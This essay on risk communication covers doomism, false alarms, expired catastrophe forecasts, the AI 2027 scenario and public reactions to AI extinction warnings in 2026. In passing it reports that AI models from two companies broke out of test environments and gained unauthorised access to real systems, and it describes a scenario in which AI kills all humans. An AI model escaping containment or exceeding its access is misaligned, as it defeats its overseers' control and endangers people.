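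The British Columbia researchers also tested whether alarming language causes doomism. They suspected that common metaphors might cause it, and compared the cliff edge, which suggests one point beyond which everything is lost, with the minefield, which suggests a danger that grows with every step. Mann recommends the minefield because he thinks it describes climate change more accurately. The researchers asked 1,542 Americans to read a paragraph that used one of these metaphors and either included or left out what people could do. Readers counted as doomist if they thought the problem urgent but had little confidence that people would solve it or that their own actions could help.

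The results contradicted the researchers' suspicion. Both metaphors made a solution seem more feasible without making the problem seem less urgent, but only when the paragraph included human agency. This supports mentioning what people can do. It also gives campaigners less reason to choose the minefield metaphor over the cliff edge, although the minefield is still more accurate.

The researchers' definition of doomism is also rather broad, since it would include a campaigner who expects governments to fail but thinks the attempt is worth making. The experiment measured opinions only once, right after people had read a single paragraph.

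### Complacency

Hopeful messages can also backfire, because people who hear that a problem is solvable may leave it to others. In 2016, the psychologists Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding warned that messages about progress in reducing carbon emissions can weaken people's motivation to help.

Three experiments published in 2020 compared climate messages that differed only in how they ended. According to Faunalytics' *Impact Of Affective Endings Of Climate Change Appeals*, people in the first experiment read a text with either an optimistic or a pessimistic ending. In the second, people watched a video, and the researchers made the pessimistic version by re-editing the last six seconds. In both experiments, the pessimistic ending provoked stronger emotions and made climate change seem riskier, even among conservatives, who are usually less concerned about the climate.

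This is consistent with the worry about complacency but doesn't confirm it. Without a neutral ending for comparison, we can't tell whether the optimistic ending calmed people or the pessimistic one alarmed them. A lower estimate of the risk also doesn't necessarily mean less action, since people who believe a remedy will work should think the danger is smaller than people who believe nothing will.

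The third experiment added a fatalistic ending, which suggested that it was already too late. The researchers then asked a representative sample of Americans how far they agreed that their own actions influence climate change. The answers did not differ significantly between the three endings. If fatalistic messages quickly produced doomism, or pessimistic ones reduced people's confidence in their own actions, those endings should have lowered agreement.

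People who felt stronger emotions were more likely to believe that their own actions matter, especially if they were moderates or conservatives. Faunalytics takes this as support for using negative emotion to reach people who are not yet engaged. But this is a correlation, and people who already believe that their actions matter may be more easily moved by a climate film.

The effect of a hopeful message probably depends on the reason it gives for hope. "Emissions are falling" gives people a reason to relax, because it implies that things are improving whether or not they help. "This campaign changed the law" is also optimistic, but it shows that helping works. If a remedy would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 30% to 5%, a campaigner who quotes only the 5% invites complacency, while one who quotes only the 30% leaves out the reason to act.

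### Urgency with agency

Mann advises campaigners to convey both urgency and agency, by making clear that the danger is serious and that people can still do something about it. There is fairly good evidence that conveying agency helps. Health warnings are more effective when they include information that a remedy works, and examples of successful campaigns increased several kinds of climate advocacy. Including such information takes little effort, and none of these experiments suggests that it does harm.

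The evidence for urgency is more mixed. In the six experiments that Peters and colleagues analysed, efficacy information changed behaviour only when people also felt threatened, so describing a remedy without the danger may not be enough. But frightening the many people who are already alarmed may add little. Frantz et al. suggest that beliefs about the threat may matter more for people who deny climate change, and efficacy beliefs more for those who accept it. A speaker at a climate rally could therefore talk mostly about remedies, while someone addressing sceptics would first have to persuade them there is a problem.

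Mann's advice still needs a better test. Researchers would have to vary urgency and agency separately in messages about a shared danger, then several months later measure something that takes effort, such as hours spent volunteering. The experiments on climate change described here varied only one of the two, or changed several other things at once.

The advice also suits climate change better than some other dangers. Every tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the air means slightly less warming, so a speaker can honestly tell listeners that their efforts count even if others do too little. Preventing a nuclear war or the release of an engineered germ depends much more on a few governments and laboratories. Most people can influence those only through politics, and they may reasonably doubt that political action will work.

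Telling such people they can make a difference is not enough, and it may not be true of any individual. A campaigner has to show how public pressure could lead to the remedy. In a warning about a crop-killing fungus, for example, the campaigner could say which ministry can tighten the laboratory rules, when it will decide, and where voters have won similar rules before.

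## What do false alarms and missed deadlines cost in credibility?

If a speaker was certain that disaster would strike by a given date, listeners should stop believing the prediction once the date passes without one. If the speaker gave a modest probability, even decades without a disaster may not prove much. It's less clear how closely real audiences follow this logic. Researchers have studied false alarms mostly for tornadoes, with conflicting results. Many predictions of global catastrophe have failed, but hardly anyone has measured how those failures affected public trust.

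### Forty-eight expired forecasts

In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) reviewed forecasts of climate catastrophe. According to a summary from their university, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), they collected 79 forecasts going back to the first Earth Day in 1970. The dates of 48 had passed by the end of 2020, and all 48 were wrong.

The average time to the predicted disaster barely changed. It was 22 years in the 11 forecasts made before 2000 and 21 years in the 68 later ones.

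About 43% of the forecasts that Rode and Fischbeck studied did not mention uncertainty. Scientists mentioned it in 81% of their forecasts, and non-scientists in fewer than half. Forecasts that mentioned uncertainty also had fewer search results, so the most visible forecasters were often the least qualified. Rode and Fischbeck suggest that the media may be biased against uncertainty rather than against science. Alternatively, famous people may be less careful than specialists and get more coverage whatever they say.

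Rode points out that people can observe the outcome of a truly apocalyptic forecast only when it fails. Imagine a thousand worlds, each with a forecaster who correctly announces a 50% chance of extinction on a certain day. In about 500 of them, everyone dies and nobody is left to credit the forecaster. In the rest, people survive and count the forecast as another failure. Survivors would therefore see a record of no successes whether their forecasters were good or bad.

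Strictly speaking, this applies only to extinction. People would survive the collapse of an ecosystem and could check whether it happened when predicted, so a failed forecast of collapse counts against the forecaster as usual.

Some of the dates in such warnings are deadlines for action, which are harder to check. In 2009 Prince Charles, now King Charles III, said that the world had fewer than 100 months to change its behaviour before it risked catastrophic climate change. That period ended in the summer of 2017, but he could have been right even if nothing special happened then, because a point of no return can pass unnoticed. But he has also replaced expired dates with new ones, as Rode complains, and a listener may reasonably conclude that the old ones were never firm.

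Rode and Fischbeck compare repeated failed predictions to the boy who cried wolf and argue that such failures can undermine trust in climate science. That is plausible, but their search-result data measure attention, not trust.

### What tornado warnings show

About 75% of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, according to Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) in *Cry Wolf Effect?*. In four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern states, they found little sign that false alarms make people complacent. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they are, and their impressions did not match their own county's record. Neither a county's actual false-alarm rate nor its number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

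Trainor (2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves, even though their impressions of how often false alarms happened did not match their county's record. People also disagreed about what a false alarm is. If a tornado hits the next town, a family might consider the warning a false alarm, while forecasters count it as a success.

American tornado casualty records from 1986 to 2004 support the view that false alarms weaken later warnings. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in places with more false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12 to 29% more expected deaths and 14 to 32% more injuries.

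It is odd that a false alarm rate people don't notice should affect what they do. They may pick up habits from neighbours without forming any opinion about the warnings' accuracy, or counties with many false alarms may differ in some way the statistics missed, such as how many tornadoes strike at night. I would not dismiss the effect, because deaths are a more objective measure than survey answers, but its size is uncertain.

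In an experiment, the psychologists Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked volunteers to decide whether to treat roads against ice, with advice from a forecasting system. When the system gave many false alarms, people trusted it less and followed its advice less often, though the effect was modest. They followed the advice more often and made better decisions when it came with the probability of freezing. This suggests that admitting uncertainty need not weaken a warning.

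Failing to warn people can also damage trust. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* contrasts two volcanic crises. In 1976, authorities evacuated the area around La Soufrière, a Caribbean volcano, but the major eruption they feared did not happen. Later reviewers judged the evacuation justified. Failures to warn before the 1985 eruption of Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia, which killed more than 20,000 people, drew lasting criticism.

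We can't use tornado research to estimate how much a false alarm about the end of the world damages credibility. Tornadoes strike somewhere in the United States every year, so a family whose house was spared still knows that the danger is real. Nobody has seen a full-scale nuclear war or a hostile superintelligence, so after several false alarms people may doubt that the danger exists at all.

### What a quiet period should teach

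Suppose one expert puts the risk of nuclear war at 10% per decade and another puts it at 0.1%. A decade then passes without a war. The first expert thought this had a 90% chance of happening and the second a 99.9% chance, so a listener should multiply the odds in favour of the first by

0.9 / 0.999 ≈ 0.90

Five quiet decades multiply the odds by 0.90 five times over, or about 0.59. For a listener who began by finding the two experts equally credible, the result is:

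| Quiet decades | Odds multiplied by | Probability that the 10% expert is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.90 | 47% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 37% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 26% |
| 22 | 0.10 | 9% |

Bringing the odds down to one in ten takes about 220 years of peace. The roughly eight decades since 1945 should more than halve them, which supports the view that the Doomsday Clock exaggerates. But a listener who started at 50% would still be at about 30%, and the near misses of the Cold War should push that figure up again.

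A third expert was certain that war would come within the decade. The multiplier is then zero, because the forecast left no chance of peace, and one decade without war refutes it. At 99% certainty the multiplier is about 0.01, which is nearly as bad. Campaigners who remove the uncertainty from a forecast to make it more alarming therefore also make it much easier to refute.

However, a danger can be real even if the forecast date passes without a catastrophe. An expert who was certain of disaster may have identified a real risk but greatly overstated its probability. The absence of past catastrophes is also weak evidence about a new danger. A century without an AI catastrophe is unsurprising when nobody had an AI capable of causing one.

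Some philosophers would change their minds even less than the table suggests when a predicted extinction doesn't happen, because nobody would have been left to observe it if it had. Others disagree, and the point hardly matters for a nuclear war that leaves survivors.

### When to warn

A good forecaster will still give false alarms. Let p be the probability of the danger, K the cost of a false alarm and L the loss that a warning avoids if the danger is real. Warning costs K if nothing happens, so its expected cost is (1 − p)K. Silence costs L if the danger is real, or pL on average. Warning is better when pL is larger than (1 − p)K, which means

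p > K / (K + L)

If a missed disaster is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, a warning is justified once the probability of disaster reaches 10%. If it is 99 times as harmful, the threshold falls to 1%, and 99 out of 100 warnings issued at that threshold will be false.

About 75% of American tornado warnings are false alarms. Warning at a probability of 25% is sensible if a missed tornado is at least three times as bad as an unnecessary trip to the basement, and most people would put the ratio much higher. *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* makes the same argument for earthquakes. An alert is useful only if the precaution does less harm than it prevents, so all users must tolerate some false alerts.

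The threshold for issuing a warning depends on what it asks people to do. *From El Niño forecasts to proportionate public health action* notes that officials can review a laboratory's preparations on weak evidence, because the review takes few resources and is useful even if the forecast is wrong, but that they need greater confidence to reorganise hospitals. Similarly, a one in a hundred risk might justify a research budget but not a worldwide ban on a profitable technology.

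Lost credibility belongs in K. Suppose a false alarm wastes 1 unit of effort and L is 99, so the threshold is 1%. Now suppose it also makes people ignore a tenth of the next genuine warning, which would have avoided another loss of 99. The false alarm then costs 1 + 9.9 = 10.9, and the threshold rises to

10.9 / (10.9 + 99) ≈ 10%

A modest loss of trust therefore makes the forecaster wait for ten times as much evidence. The volcano cases are a reason to warn on less evidence, because a missed disaster also reduces trust, and that loss belongs in L.

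With extinction, L is so large that almost any probability passes the test, which is the same problem as with Schell's infinite stake. A public that heard a warning about every one-in-a-million threat to humanity would soon stop listening to any of them, so K has to include the attention each warning takes from the others.

The rule also covers only when to warn. A campaigner who thinks the risk is 10% may have excellent reasons to raise the alarm, but those reasons don't justify announcing that disaster is coming. The eruption study recommends presenting alerts as signs of raised risk, because people lose patience fastest with alerts that sound like yes-or-no predictions and repeatedly turn out wrong.

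### Famines that nothing could prevent

The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* in 1968 by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over. He wrote that "in the 1970s hundreds of millions of people will starve to death" despite any crash programmes, and that nothing could now prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate.

Famines killed millions of people in the 1970s, notably in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia, but not the hundreds of millions Ehrlich had predicted, and the world's death rate fell. India, which he thought could not feed its growing population, more than doubled its wheat harvest between 1965 and 1972 with new varieties, fertiliser and irrigation.

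Ehrlich's own wording rules out the defence that his warning helped prevent the famine, since he said that no programme could prevent it. Plant breeders had also begun developing the new wheat in Mexico in the 1940s, long before his book. He later described some of the book's passages as scenarios, not predictions, and they may have been, but the famous opening was a flat prediction with a date. In 2009 he and Anne Ehrlich wrote that the book had been too optimistic about the future.

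Ehrlich's false alarm could have done great harm if governments had followed all of his advice. He supported a proposal to stop sending food to countries that seemed beyond saving, including India. A false warning that people are beyond rescue can harm them by discouraging others from trying to help.

Ehrlich went on forecasting environmental collapse, which by Rode's account he sometimes described as a near certainty. In 1980 he also bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive over ten years, and lost when all five became cheaper after inflation. Critics of environmental warnings still bring up the bet, but it was weak evidence because metal prices swing widely and he would have won over many other ten-year periods. His prediction of famine failed much more clearly.

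### Nuclear winter and the Kuwait oil fires

In 1983 Carl Sagan and four colleagues calculated that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could block the sun and bring freezing temperatures in midsummer, which they called nuclear winter. Three years later the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a model that included the oceans and air movement, and found a milder effect that people nicknamed "nuclear autumn".

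The theory seemed to get a partial test in 1991. Before the Gulf War, Sagan warned that if Iraq set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming across much of South Asia. Retreating Iraqi troops lit more than 600 wells. Under the smoke it was dark at noon and the temperature fell by several degrees, but little of the smoke reached the stratosphere, where it could have lasted for months, and Asia's harvests were not disrupted. In *The Demon-Haunted World*, Sagan later listed the forecast among his own mistakes.

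His opponents treated the mistake as evidence against nuclear winter, and it was, up to a point. Suppose that if the theory were right, there was an even chance that smoke from oil wells would rise so high, and that if it were wrong, the chance was only 10%. The failure would then multiply the odds in favour of the theory by

0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.56

That is about the same as five quiet decades in the earlier example. These numbers are invented, but a modest change of mind seems right, because hundreds of separate oil fires in a desert are not much like a burning city.

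Later evidence has given the theory more support. Climate models from 2007 onwards again produced severe and lasting cold after a large nuclear war, and in 2022 Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated that the resulting famine could kill more than five billion people. Satellites have tracked smoke from Canadian and Australian forest fires into the stratosphere, where it rose further as the sun heated it. Researchers still disagree about how much soot burning cities would produce, but Sagan's mistake about Kuwait in 1991 was not a good enough reason to drop the whole subject.

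### The year 2000 bug

In the late 1990s, engineers warned that computers storing the year as two digits would mistake 2000 for 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. On 1 January 2000 almost nothing went wrong, and many people concluded that the warnings had been a hoax or a way for consultants to make money.

The quiet night of the Y2K rollover could not show whether the bug had been serious, because little would go wrong whether repairs had fixed a serious bug or the bug had never been serious. If the chance of a quiet night was 90% in the first case and 100% in the second, the quiet night should reduce the odds that the danger had been real by only a tenth.

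Better evidence comes from before 2000 and from places that prepared less. In the mid-1990s some shops' tills crashed when customers paid with cards expiring in 2000, so the fault was real. Repairs missed some systems, including a hospital computer in Sheffield that miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. But Italy, Russia and many small businesses had prepared far less than large American companies and also had little trouble. They relied less on old custom-written programs, and some got repaired software from their suppliers, but the economist John Quiggin argued that much of the money spent on preparation was wasted and that many users could have fixed faults as they appeared.

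Both camps are probably right about different machines. Banks and airlines had good reason to check their systems beforehand, while someone with an ageing office computer could afford to wait. The campaign had unusual advantages as a warning, including a deadline that nobody could dispute or postpone, a known remedy, and owners who would bear the consequences of their own mistakes. It was still remembered as a false alarm. A public list of the faults that engineers found and fixed would have helped people see what they had paid for.

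### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how AI might develop up to the end of 2027. In the scenario, a leading company automates all its coding, then uses AI to build better AI and reaches superintelligence within the year. In one of the two endings, the AI kills all humans by mid-2030.

The date in the title was easy to misunderstand. In November 2025 the team added a note to the website explaining that 2027 had been the single year they thought most likely, and that their median dates had been somewhat later. The median is the date by which an event has a 50% chance of having happened. Suppose the chance is 5% for 2026, 20% for 2027, 15% for 2028, 12% for 2029 and less for every year after that. The most likely year is 2027, but the total first passes 50% in 2029. A forecaster with these beliefs expects 2027 to pass without the event, so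 a newspaper that prints "2027" misleads most of its readers even though it has the most likely year right.

When the team published a new model at the end of 2025, journalists reported a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the team objected that such reports compared the most likely year in the old forecast with a different kind of figure from the new one. They also published their median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work:

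| Date of forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Late 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo's date had moved back by less than three years, not seven. The table also doesn't seem to show the familiar pattern in which a predicted apocalypse always stays 20 years away. His estimate of the time remaining shrank from about 52 years in 2018 to 3 in 2025, then grew to 5.

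The team has been unusually willing to grade itself. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The best score on a standard programming test reached 74.5% by mid-2025, against a predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue slightly exceeded their forecast, at about $20 billion against $18 billion. In August the AI Futures Project raised its overall estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. It also conceded a clear miss, since the Chinese government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026 as the scenario described.

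Meanwhile, the forecast dates had begun to move earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. A much larger change came in November, after METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying research at the AI company Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

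That estimate is rough. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the tests, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

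Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that if METR is right, AI is now speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which puts this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. They all now think AI that can replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down. They estimate a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so much acceleration by November was below 4% under even their most aggressive model.

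By late 2026 the scenario, which had earlier looked too fast, looked partly too slow, and its main predictions had not yet come due. The January headlines about a delay were premature, and so is calling the scenario vindicated now. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that forecast dates should move earlier but thinks some people are overreacting to one report. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He adds that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it falls apart when 2027 passes uneventfully.

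We can work out beforehand what a quiet 2027 should do to the team's credibility. Take 50%, the middle of their range for the automation of all white-collar work before 2028, and compare it with a sceptic who gives 5%. If it doesn't happen, the odds in the team's favour should change by

0.5 / 0.95 ≈ 0.53

If it does happen, they should rise by a factor of 0.5 / 0.05 = 10. Missing this one prediction would therefore do little damage to the team's credibility, although people who remember only the title may be less forgiving.

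Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. The general public and people with excellent records in forecasting world politics underestimated AI the most. AI experts also expected slower progress than occurred, and it was mainly the heads of AI companies who were too optimistic, by a small margin. Many people who expected slow progress were less accurate than those who expected fast progress, but they had no failed prediction of catastrophe to explain.

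### Deadlines in climate politics

Asayama and colleagues think the "12 years" slogan will damage climate politics. If 2030 arrives and life goes on much as before, people who expected a catastrophe may become cynical about the science. Others may believe the last chance has gone and give up. Asayama and colleagues asked the IPCC to challenge the deadline openly.

One of those colleagues, the geographer Mike Hulme, has extended the argument in his own essays. He says that climate change has no cliff edge in 2030 or at 1.5°C, so it can never simply be "too late". He also worries that politicians who declare an emergency may judge every policy by its effect on carbon dioxide and neglect poverty, health or peace. They may also feel entitled to skip the debates that democracies need.

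The criticism of the cliff edge is sound, but it doesn't apply to every deadline. Power companies can't plan for "as soon as possible", and voters can't hold a minister to it. The Montreal Protocol set dates for cutting CFCs, and countries largely met them. In June 2019, eight months after the IPCC's report, Britain wrote net zero by 2050 into law. That date is useful even if nobody believes the world will end in 2051. Hulme and his colleagues mainly describe the damage done when people mistake a date for action for the date of a disaster.

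Few studies have tested their prediction about cynicism. Kohl and Stenhouse's experiment measured reactions to a deadline that was still ahead, but the worry is about how people react after one has passed. The world has crossed the 1.5°C threshold in a limited sense: 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5°C warmer than preindustrial times, but the target refers to a long-term average.

In *The best case for worst case scenarios*, climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2019) says he thinks attempts to tailor the science for effect are mostly pointless, because nobody knows with any certainty what a message will do. Dramatic claims sometimes move a debate forward and sometimes provoke a backlash. He criticizes colleagues who confidently predicted the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice by extending a curve with no physical basis. But he still wants plausible worst cases to be considered, because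 he thinks ignoring them makes them more likely.

Schmidt also doubts that scientists habitually play down the danger. A colleague replied under his post that scientists who make bold claims face consequences such as ridicule and lost credibility, and that consensus reports drift towards whatever most scientists can accept. If the colleague is right, the fear of false alarms is already making some warnings too mild.

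A campaigner who says what will happen if a deadline is missed can keep the date and lose less credibility when it passes. The warning "Emissions should fall by almost half by 2030, and every year we are late makes the world hotter" will still be true in 2031, because each year of delay adds about 0.02°C at the rate the IPCC gave in 2018.

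## How have warnings that AI could cause extinction been received?

Warnings that AI could cause human extinction attract a lot of attention, and most people agree with them in polls. But people find warnings about jobs and children more compelling, and critics suspect that talk of extinction helps AI companies sell their products. Studies of how people respond to such warnings have almost always measured what they say rather than what they do.

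### Coxon and Hubinger

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced on X that he was resigning from the AI company Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at its rival OpenAI, and he accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

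Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that the argument behind the slogan was more specific. Coxon said the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure they are under, not that it was fake. Researchers can see the hazards but carry on because they think a competitor will move faster if they stop. He also thought that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such systems.

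Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend), replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He personally put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but this time important staff members who were still at the company endorsed the warning, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

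In *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, written a week after the resignation, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) described a surge of public attention, which the heads of leading AI companies had increased by calling for a slowdown themselves. They wrote it for the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that published the one-sentence extinction statement in 2023. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

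Coxon's claim drew attention even though it was not new. The endorsements by serving staff probably helped, and so may the fact that he gave up his job to make it. Recent events had also made the danger easier to imagine. During the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Because these factors coincided, nobody can tell how much of the attention was due to the wording of the posts.

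### What "more than 10%" means

Hubinger's estimate is much more urgent than Ord's. Ord gave AI a one in ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe over a hundred years, while Hubinger thinks AI has at least a one in ten chance of killing everyone within ten years. Hubinger's figure is about ten times the risk Shulman and Thornley calculated for an American alive today of dying in a global catastrophe.

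Hubinger's figure is less unusual among AI researchers. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 of them estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% and the average was 16.2%. Hubinger's figure lies between the two, although he was talking about a single decade and the survey question set no time limit.

The estimate lost some detail as journalists repeated it. CBS News kept the "more than" in its headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, but Maxwell (2026) left it out of *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*. Maxwell also reported that Hubinger considers the current risks low, and described the 10% as the chance of extinction "without proper safeguards", a condition that does not appear in Hubinger's sentence as Stanciuc quotes it.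 Someone who read both reports couldn't tell whether he had given a conditional warning or an overall forecast.

His post presented the threat as severe and imminent but offered almost no remedy, so Witte's model would predict avoidance or denial rather than action. Sanders's proposed bill at least gave people something to support or oppose.

### The sales pitch

In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, argues that a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising for AI companies. He notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks what could seem more powerful to an investor than a technology that can end civilisation. If AI can do that, he writes, "it can surely handle some work emails". He adds that warnings like Coxon's advertise AI whether or not anyone intends it.

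Coxon had anticipated the charge and wrote that his post was "not a marketing stunt". The charge fits him badly, since he told people that two companies were behaving irresponsibly and then left the industry. It fits company leaders better, although their companies' advertisements don't seem to rely on warnings of doom. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and helping people start businesses. If talk of extinction does help companies promote AI, it presumably appeals to investors rather than customers.

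According to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in its initial public offering on 19 November, the most any company has raised in one. The day before, a statement that now has more than 1,000 signatories criticised the risks Anthropic was taking. The warnings did not scare investors off. Serazio's theory would explain this, but investors may also have simply ignored the warnings.

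A motive to exaggerate makes a warning less informative, but it doesn't make it false. Suppose an AI company would warn of extinction with a probability of 60% if the danger were real and 50% if it were not, because the warning is good for business either way. Hearing it should then multiply the odds that the danger is real by

0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2

A listener who started at 10% would move to about 12%. People who distrust the company should therefore largely ignore its warning and look for other evidence, but they have no reason to conclude that AI is safe.

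Some employees of a large company will probably resign in alarm even if the danger is imaginary. If one in a thousand would do so each year, a company with 5,000 staff should expect about five such resignations. A resignation is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, even though the speaker gives up a job. Outsiders can learn more from what a departing researcher saw than from the departure.

Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, complains that Coxon gave little detail about how AI might wipe out humanity and no evidence that it would. Jones calls such warnings "criti-hype", meaning exaggerated self-criticism that makes a technology look powerful, and blames journalists for repeating round numbers without asking where they come from. He says a suspicious public may conclude that the warnings hide everyday harms such as copyright theft, that a share sale is coming, or that a company wants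 regulation that would raise its rivals' costs.

This criticism is striking because Jones was writing for Pull the Plug, a group that campaigns against AI companies and organises marches. He thinks the threat is very real, mentioning AI that builds biological weapons or attacks critical infrastructure, and he worries that exaggeration will stop people from believing in it. But he goes too far in saying that none of the industry's warnings, including those about loss of control, has come true. By the time he wrote this in October, two companies had announced that their models had escaped from tests. Those incidents were far from catastrophic, but they were small examples of what the companies had warned about.

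### Who counts as an expert?

The science writer Philip Ball makes a broader objection in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in *Prospect* in October 2026. He finds it odd that a junior researcher started such a panic by repeating what others had said for years, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Ball thinks journalists let the industry set the terms of the debate because they assumed that the people who make AI must know best what it will do. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed" in the news.

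Ball admits that he cannot dismiss Geoffrey Hinton as a foot soldier. Hinton won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI and left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about its dangers. The day after Coxon's post, he told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", and the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball thinks the industry has spent years training people to respond like that.

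Ball is right that being good at building AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting extinction. An interviewer could reasonably have asked Hinton how anyone arrives at 10% and what would change his mind. But Ball says the real counter-argument concerns the framing and not the probabilities. That leaves the main question, how likely the catastrophe is, unanswered even for someone who accepts everything he says about the industry's influence.

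Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised AI companies for years, disputes the forecast itself. He has long doubted that language models like today's will lead to superintelligence, and he thinks humanity would be hard to wipe out because people are widely dispersed and resourceful. His doubt about language models looks weaker than it did, because AI has advanced faster than most forecasters expected. His argument about human survival doesn't depend on the pace of progress, but Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that people's resourcefulness wouldn't protect them from something far more resourceful. Even so, Marcus signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, and has argued that unreliable AI can do serious harm without being superintelligent.

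### Do extinction stories distract people?

Another common complaint is that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and disinformation. In a study published in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, and others read headlines about its present harms or its benefits.

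In a study, headlines warning that AI could cause extinction made participants more concerned about catastrophe but not less concerned about AI's present harms. Participants remained more worried about present harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they had read.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that people have a fixed amount of worry and can direct it at only one danger at a time. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because a parliament has limited time for hearings and a newspaper has one front page, so extinction could still crowd out other subjects there. Reading a few headlines also differs from hearing about extinction every day for a month, as many people did in September 2026.

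### Eighteen messages

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked which warnings about AI were most likely to get people to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

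Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. A person therefore saw each message about

15 × 4 / 18 ≈ 3.3

times, alongside different rivals. This method prevents people from rating everything highly, and it shows which messages they prefer and roughly by how much.

Of the six themes, jobs ranked first overall, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, and did best with people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth. The three messages about children did about equally well, which suggests that the subject mattered more than the wording. In the mental health theme, by contrast, a single unpopular message pulled down the average.

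Campaigners can use the result to decide which of these messages to put first, but not to judge whether any of them works. Suppose three messages would persuade 30%, 28% and 26% of an audience to sign a petition. The third would rank last although it is nearly as good as the first. The ranking would be the same if the messages persuaded 3%, 2% and 1%. Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group and did not ask anyone to sign anything.

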